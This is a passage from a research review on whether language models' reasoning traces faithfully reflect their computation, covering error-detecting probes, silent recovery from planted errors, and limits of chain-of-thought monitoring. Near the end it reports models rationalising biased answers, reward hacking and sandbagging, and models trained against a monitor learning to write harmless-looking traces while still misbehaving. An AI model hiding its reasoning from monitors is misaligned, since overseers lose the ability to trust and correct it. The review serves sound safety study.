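Bulut also rebuilt an early-warning probe from earlier research, using 128 MATH problems that the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 had attempted 256 times each. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe scored 0.849 across problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, and it did no better at any later point up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 at best, and most of that signal came from three problems. An early probe can therefore score well across problems while providing almost no information about whether a particular attempt has made a mistake.

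These tests cover only the opening of a trace, and activations might contain more information after an error has occurred. Yuan and colleagues compared complete correct and wrong traces for the same problem. In four non-reasoning models, wrong traces received higher error scores than correct ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. For the distilled R1 model, correct traces received higher scores, but the difference was not statistically reliable and was based on only 14 problems.

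So there is probably some internal sign of error in a finished trace, but it is much weaker than you would expect from the 0.95 figure, and "hidden awareness" overstates it. Yang and Jia found that wrong answers the model doesn't retract mostly look like correct ones internally, which is further evidence against the idea that models usually notice their errors and hide them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

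To correct an early error, a model or a monitoring system would need to know where it is. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted failed traces from many points and estimated how often the continuations succeeded. This let them sort the failures into three groups:

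- The model almost never solved the problem, even from the beginning.
- One step brought the success rate down to 10% or less for the rest of the trace.
- The model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

The first group made up more than half of the failures. In the second group, the damaging step usually came late, so the model could still have recovered for most of the trace. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that many first wrong commitments come early, because a model can make a serious mistake and still have a reasonable chance of correcting it for some time afterwards.

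A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only text features, such as sentence count and backtracking frequency, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the hidden states added little. In the larger model, the probe still rated the answer as more likely right than wrong in 81% of the failures caused by a single step, compared with 47% of the failures the model could still have recovered from.

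Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the damaging step with probes, including some trained for that purpose on the smaller model. No single probe did better than guessing a late step from the length of the trace, without using the model's internal states.

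## Silent recovery and the trace as a record of reasoning

Probes seldom locate an error, so anyone checking a model's work has to rely mostly on its reasoning trace. Silent recovery complicates this, because the trace then contains a mistake that doesn't affect the final answer.

### Early tests of reliance on the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic used its written reasoning to answer multiple-choice questions. Its traces were short, about four sentences on average. In one test, the researchers made the model answer at different points before it had finished its reasoning. In another, they planted a mistake in one sentence of the trace and recorded how often the answer changed.

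The results varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Averaged over its possible positions in the reasoning, a planted mistake changed about half of the AQuA answers but only about 7% of the answers to the easiest science questions. Without reasoning, the model already answered 96% of those science questions correctly, compared with 28% on AQuA.

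Larger models seemed to rely less on their reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that the larger model's reasoning was less faithful. But a model that can solve a problem without a written trace will usually give the same answer with one, whether or not it used the trace.

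The test with planted mistakes has a different weakness. The model wrote the rest of the trace after the mistake, so it could have pointed out the mistake and corrected it. Its answer would then have stayed the same, and this would have been scored as the model ignoring its reasoning.

### Acknowledged and silent recovery under different conditions

Yee and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the traces. They planted numerical errors in correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B had written for school word problems, and three annotators sorted the recoveries. Their "faithful" category is broader than acknowledged recovery, because it includes traces that never mention a mistake but redo the calculation or state the right value immediately after the error. In an "unfaithful" recovery, the right value appears with no visible source or after incoherent text.

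They first varied the size of the error by adding either 1 or 101 to a number. They then gave the model more reason to expect errors, either by replacing ten characters in the earlier text at random or by asking it to notice and fix any mistakes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of all GSM8K responses that were faithful recoveries, then the percentage that were unfaithful recoveries.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-3-70B |
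|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 | 50.7 / 28.4 | 2.7 / 65.0 | 2.6 / 29.2 |
| Error of 101 | 81.1 / 16.7 | 1.8 / 87.9 | 7.0 / 72.3 |
| Error of up to 3 | 51.8 / 26.8 | 3.2 / 66.4 | 1.1 / 41.1 |
| Error of up to 3, with typos before it | 69.2 / 14.3 | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.8 / 51.5 |
| Error of up to 3, with a request to fix mistakes | 65.2 / 14.7 | 15.9 / 60.9 | 4.2 / 38.4 |

All three models recovered more often from large errors. GPT-4's additional recoveries were faithful, while those of the other two models were mostly unfaithful.

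The last experiment, which tested only GPT-4, varied the evidence for the right value. After a copying error, such as writing 28 apples instead of 23, the model can still find the right value earlier in the text, but after a calculation error it can't. In a propagated error, the wrong result appears twice, which makes it look better supported.

| Type of error | GSM8K | SVAMP (simpler word problems) |
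|---|---|---|
| Copying | 58.1 / 36.9 | 67.6 / 30.2 |
| Calculation | 51.8 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 21.4 |
| Propagated | 12.8 / 13.6 | 13.6 / 40.9 |

GPT-4 recovered from nearly all copying errors. When it saw the wrong result twice, faithful recoveries became much rarer on both datasets, but unfaithful recoveries became more common on SVAMP.

Yee and colleagues interpret these results using a method from neuropsychology called dissociation. If the same change affects two behaviours differently, the two probably don't share all their causes. They conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms, and that models have two modes of reasoning. They also write that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other, but their tables don't support that. For example, larger errors increased both kinds in Llama-3, and propagated errors reduced both on GSM8K.

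A single mechanism could explain much of the pattern. A model might carry an error forward when there is little evidence against it, use the right value without comment when there is more, and mention the error only when the evidence is strong. Stronger evidence would then turn some failures into silent recoveries and some silent recoveries into acknowledged ones. The share of silent recoveries could rise or fall, depending on which change was more common.

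Claude 3 Opus doesn't fit this explanation, however. It recovered 98.6% of the time when the text contained typos, almost always unfaithfully. When asked to fix mistakes, it recovered only 76.8% of the time, but faithful recoveries were more than ten times as common. So whether a model recovers and whether its recovery is visible in the text seem to have partly different causes. The data support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that there are two modes of reasoning.

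### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Silent recovery also occurs in reasoning models, which write far more before they answer. For each problem, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace that ended with an arithmetic error, then let four reasoning models continue it. They checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer.

On GSM8K, the three distilled R1 models reached the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases, but corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6%. On harder MATH problems, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected errors in the trace much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases, and recovered silently in 20.1%.

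The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations and the effects of several other changes. The table shows the percentage of silent recoveries on GSM8K.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| Problems rewritten with new numbers and names | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
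| Question hidden from the model | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Final answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning ended right after the error | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| "Wait" added to the reasoning | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |

The rewritten problems make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Phan and colleagues also argue that the models weren't ignoring the trace, since silent recovery continued when the models couldn't see the question. But the example they print for this test doesn't rule out a fresh calculation. It uses the $18 problem from the opening section, in which a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The trace contains the false sum but also all the numbers needed to work out the right answer, so R1-32B could have added 3 and 4 again and reached $18 without the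 question.

The bottom two rows of the table show that Qwen3-4B recovered silently in 80.5% of cases when its reasoning ended right after the error, but in only 20.1% when it could continue and often corrected the error openly. A high rate of silent recovery can therefore mean that a model had little chance to correct itself in the trace.

### A hidden critique mechanism

Phan and colleagues think the models detect the error internally, and they looked for a direction in the activations that represents this ability. They averaged a model's activations as it wrote its final answer, separately for runs where it had silently recovered and for ordinary runs with correct reasoning. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. When they converted it into the words it makes more likely, these included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

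Adding the critique vector to the activations raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. On ProcessBench, adding the vector made all four models better at finding errors and subtracting it made them worse, though overall accuracy changed by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. On unedited MATH problems, adding the critique vector changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points.

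These experiments show that the vector affects how readily a model finds and corrects errors, but not that silent recoveries begin with hidden detection. Phan and colleagues took the activations from the final answer, where a recovering model was already contradicting its trace. A model that had redone the sum without detecting the error would also contradict its trace there.

The same objection applies to a probe trained to distinguish recoveries from failures after a planted error. Its AUROC on new GSM8K problems was between 0.89 and 0.99, but it also used activations from the final answer, and by then the text contained either the right calculation or the wrong one.

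### Why silent recovery need not be concealment

A model can recover silently from an error without detecting it. The question is still in its context when it writes its final answer, so it can calculate the answer afresh, just as a student might copy a wrong total into their notes but get the sum right on the answer sheet. Silent recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the error and hid it.

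Concealment would also require the model to detect the error and have a reason not to mention it. None of these experiments tested whether the model had such a reason, and in at least some cases it may not have detected the error.

Opening the answer with "Based on my thinking above" made silent recovery less common in all four models. Because the phrase should encourage a model to rely on its trace, this supports the idea that fresh calculation plays a part in silent recovery. But R1-32B's printed answer begins with the phrase and then contradicts the reasoning it refers to, so the phrase is poor evidence that an answer came from the trace.

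### Bypass, correction and propagation

A model can recalculate an answer only if it can do the calculation, so silent recovery should be more common on easy tasks. We can check this against Jia and Mu's results for Gemma-2-9B-IT. In the table, bypass corresponds to silent recovery, correction corresponds to acknowledged recovery, and propagation means the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

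| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu describe the trace as "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. Results for Llama-3.1-8B support this broad pattern, with propagation rising from 12.4% on GSM8K to 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

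The division between bypass and correction is uncertain because it depends on the instructions given to the judging model. Human annotators also found that the labels in the table count too many cases as corrections. Propagation is easier to judge, but the scoring sometimes marked right answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators put propagation there at 24%, compared with 44% from the study's labels. The annotators still found less propagation on MMLU (15%) and none on GSM8K, so the pattern holds, but the differences are smaller than in the table.

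"Decorative" may also be too strong a word for the traces on easy tasks. A model that bypasses a planted error can reach the answer without the altered step, but it may still have used the original step before the edit. Jia and Mu accept that a trace could accurately describe the model's computation even if the model has other ways to reach the answer.

They also tried to change the outcome by steering Gemma. Adding a single direction from a probe failed to turn one type of outcome into another across 11,556 generations. A combination of eight directions changed 14 of 57 propagation cases at the strongest setting. Phan and colleagues had more success, but they steered different models and measured changes in accuracy.

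### Silent correction of natural errors

Planting errors lets researchers study recovery on problems a model can usually solve. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models silently fix their own errors. They gave about 23,000 mathematics and physics problems to five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the responses for mistakes that a later step fixed without comment.

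Arcuschin and colleagues found silently corrected errors in at most 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K and at most 2.14% on the other datasets. They treat this as a negative result. They suspect that the models had seen the problems in training and remembered the answers, although their direct evidence of memorisation is a few examples from a mathematics competition.

Even these low rates may be too high, because some of the published examples are doubtful. In one, DeepSeek-V3 calculates a negative price for a banana, writes that there must be an error in the problem, and continues with the positive value, so the recovery is hardly silent. In another, Llama 3.3 writes that a javelin thrower must stand at least one foot beyond a dragon's reach, but never uses this in its calculation.

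A share of correct responses also understates how often models recover, since most correct responses contain no error to recover from. The unedited runs by Phan and colleagues allow a better comparison. When a model's own reasoning ended in a wrong value, its final answer was right 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The distilled R1 models silently recovered from planted errors on GSM8K more than half the time.

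This difference makes sense if models often recover silently by recalculating, since a model that made the mistake itself may well repeat it, as the experiment with artificial training errors suggested.

### Did the steps cause the answer?

Readers can draw several conclusions from a trace, each needing different evidence. The most basic is that the written steps caused the answer. Experiments can test this directly by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. They suggest that it is often true on tasks that are hard for the model, but much less safe to assume on easy ones.

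Arcuschin and colleagues found evidence against treating the trace as a record of reasoning, without editing any traces. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no. They looked for pairs where a model tended to give the same answer to both questions and that answer matched its general bias on questions of that type.

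In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the question was reversed, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. In one of these traces, it dropped the hemisphere argument and justified its answer by claiming that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

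GPT-4o mini showed this pattern on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04%. The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but they apply to only one kind of bias. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts could then determine its answer. They consider rationalisation more likely, partly because probes could predict some of the bias before the reasoning began.

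### Does "wait" mark a real change?

Earlier experiments found that written backtracking is more common when a model's internal preference is unstable, and that models express more doubt after planted errors. But a model can also write "wait" without changing its answer, as a run from Phan and colleagues illustrates.

In that run, the researchers added "Wait" after R1-32B had worked out that the eggs would bring in $20. The model wrote that this didn't seem right, checked the calculation and confirmed $20. It then ended its reasoning and gave the correct answer, $18, without commenting on the change.

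The cue did help in many other cases. Phan and colleagues report that it let models fix errors openly on GSM8K, and R1-32B's rate of silent recovery fell from 74.0% to 30.3%. So "wait" often leads to a real correction, but the reader has to check what follows, because a different result in the next few lines is much better evidence of a correction than an expression of doubt.

### Does the trace leave out any changes?

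A trace doesn't always record a model's changes of mind. Silent recovery shows this whenever the reasoning concludes with one answer and the model gives another. The low rates in unedited runs suggest that such visible mismatches are rare, but they don't measure how often a model switches answers before writing either one down.

Traces can also leave out influences from the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to each question. The models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study the paper cites, R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time. The rate depends on the test, but in both studies the traces often omitted something that influenced the answer.

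A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the trace is complete either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how well the written connections between steps explain what a model writes next. For each step, they identified the earlier steps that logically support it. They then split the model's dependence on its earlier text into two parts:

total dependence = dependence on supporting steps + dependence on other steps

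The trace is less faithful by their definition as the second part grows. In the cafeteria problem, the line "8 + 6 = 14" needs only the question and the earlier result of 8. If the model's probability of writing that line also depended on an unrelated remark, the remark would count towards the second part.

Across mathematics and other multistep tasks, less faithful traces were associated with greater uncertainty about the answer but had no consistent relationship with its correctness. The method is limited for studying silent recovery because it measures dependence on earlier steps after taking the question into account. If a model calculated its answer entirely from the question, the answer would depend on none of the steps, and neither part of the method would detect this.

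### Explanation and monitoring

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step should affect the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion should result from the stated reasoning, and not from something else such as a hint.
- **Completeness:** the trace should include every important cause.
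- **Soundness:** the reasoning should be valid.

A model that starts with 28 apples and follows the arithmetic to 14 may have recorded exactly what it did, but its trace would fail the soundness condition because the reasoning contains a mistake. Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. Someone studying errors should drop soundness because they need accurate records of mistakes.

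They argue that silent correction violates relevance, completeness and soundness. They still consider such a trace partially useful, and note that a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. Their claim that such corrections appear frequently in multistep mathematics is too strong. They cite Arcuschin and colleagues, whose published results now suggest the opposite.

They have a stronger case about how other researchers use traces. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, using selected excerpts from each. The papers were posted between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the trace reflecting the model's real computation. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of these.

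Korbak and colleagues (2025) and Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued the opposing case, that traces are informative on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. If the model needs the trace to reach its answer, the trace can't merely justify an answer the model had already worked out. Someone monitoring the model would then have a chance of catching a dangerous plan in the text.

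The results on task difficulty support part of this argument. Planted errors generally had more influence on tasks that models found harder, and Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be more faithful on such tasks. They also recommend that people keep using traces for monitoring. The two sides disagree more about how much a trace must reveal before anyone relies on it than about whether traces are useful.

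*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the argument from necessity. It reports cases in which monitoring failed even though the model needed its trace to reach the answer. Rationalising an answer the model already had can't explain these failures. The study therefore distinguishes between needing a trace to reach the answer and needing it to process whatever the monitor is looking for.

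That distinction also applies to silent recovery. A model may need to write out a long calculation to solve a problem, but it only has to look back at the question to notice that it gives 23 apples, not 28. The model doesn't need to write down that correction just because the calculation is hard.

Monitoring also works better for some behaviours than for others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* contrasts reliable detection of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) on coding tasks with mixed results for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Training can also make traces less useful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for traces that a monitor flagged, and the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

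Jia and Mu also warn that, on hard tasks, the trace can reveal an error but the model may reach a conclusion based on it before a monitor can step in. This is a serious problem if the model is about to send money or delete files, but it matters much less if an auditor reads the trace before anyone acts on the answer.

### What an auditor can infer

When a trace contains a visible correction, an auditor should check whether later steps use the new value and whether the final answer agrees with them. If the model writes "Wait, the question gives 23 apples", recalculates and answers 9, the correction probably contributed to the answer. To test this, the auditor could remove the correction and let the model continue several times. A large drop in accuracy would show that the correction mattered, while little change would suggest that the model could recover without it. Neither result would show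 that the model first detected the error when it wrote "Wait".

How well an uncorrected error predicts a wrong final answer depends on where the error came from. If a reasoning model's own trace ends in a wrong value, the final answer is probably wrong. In Phan and colleagues' unedited runs, it was wrong in at least 89% of such cases for the models they tested. If the wrong value came from a search result or another model and the task is easy, the final answer may well be right. In either case, the auditor should check the answer separately. When a right answer follows an uncorrected error, the stated reasoning doesn't fully account for the answer, but this isn't evidence that the model was hiding something.

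An auditor can verify the argument in a clean trace, and for a mathematical proof that may be enough. The trace is much weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer, especially when the model could have answered without reasoning. The auditor can learn more by asking an equivalent question in a different form, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, or by changing a number in the trace and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match the new number, the model was using that part of the trace in the edited run. If the answer stays the same, it may never have depended on the number, or the model may have silently recovered from the change.
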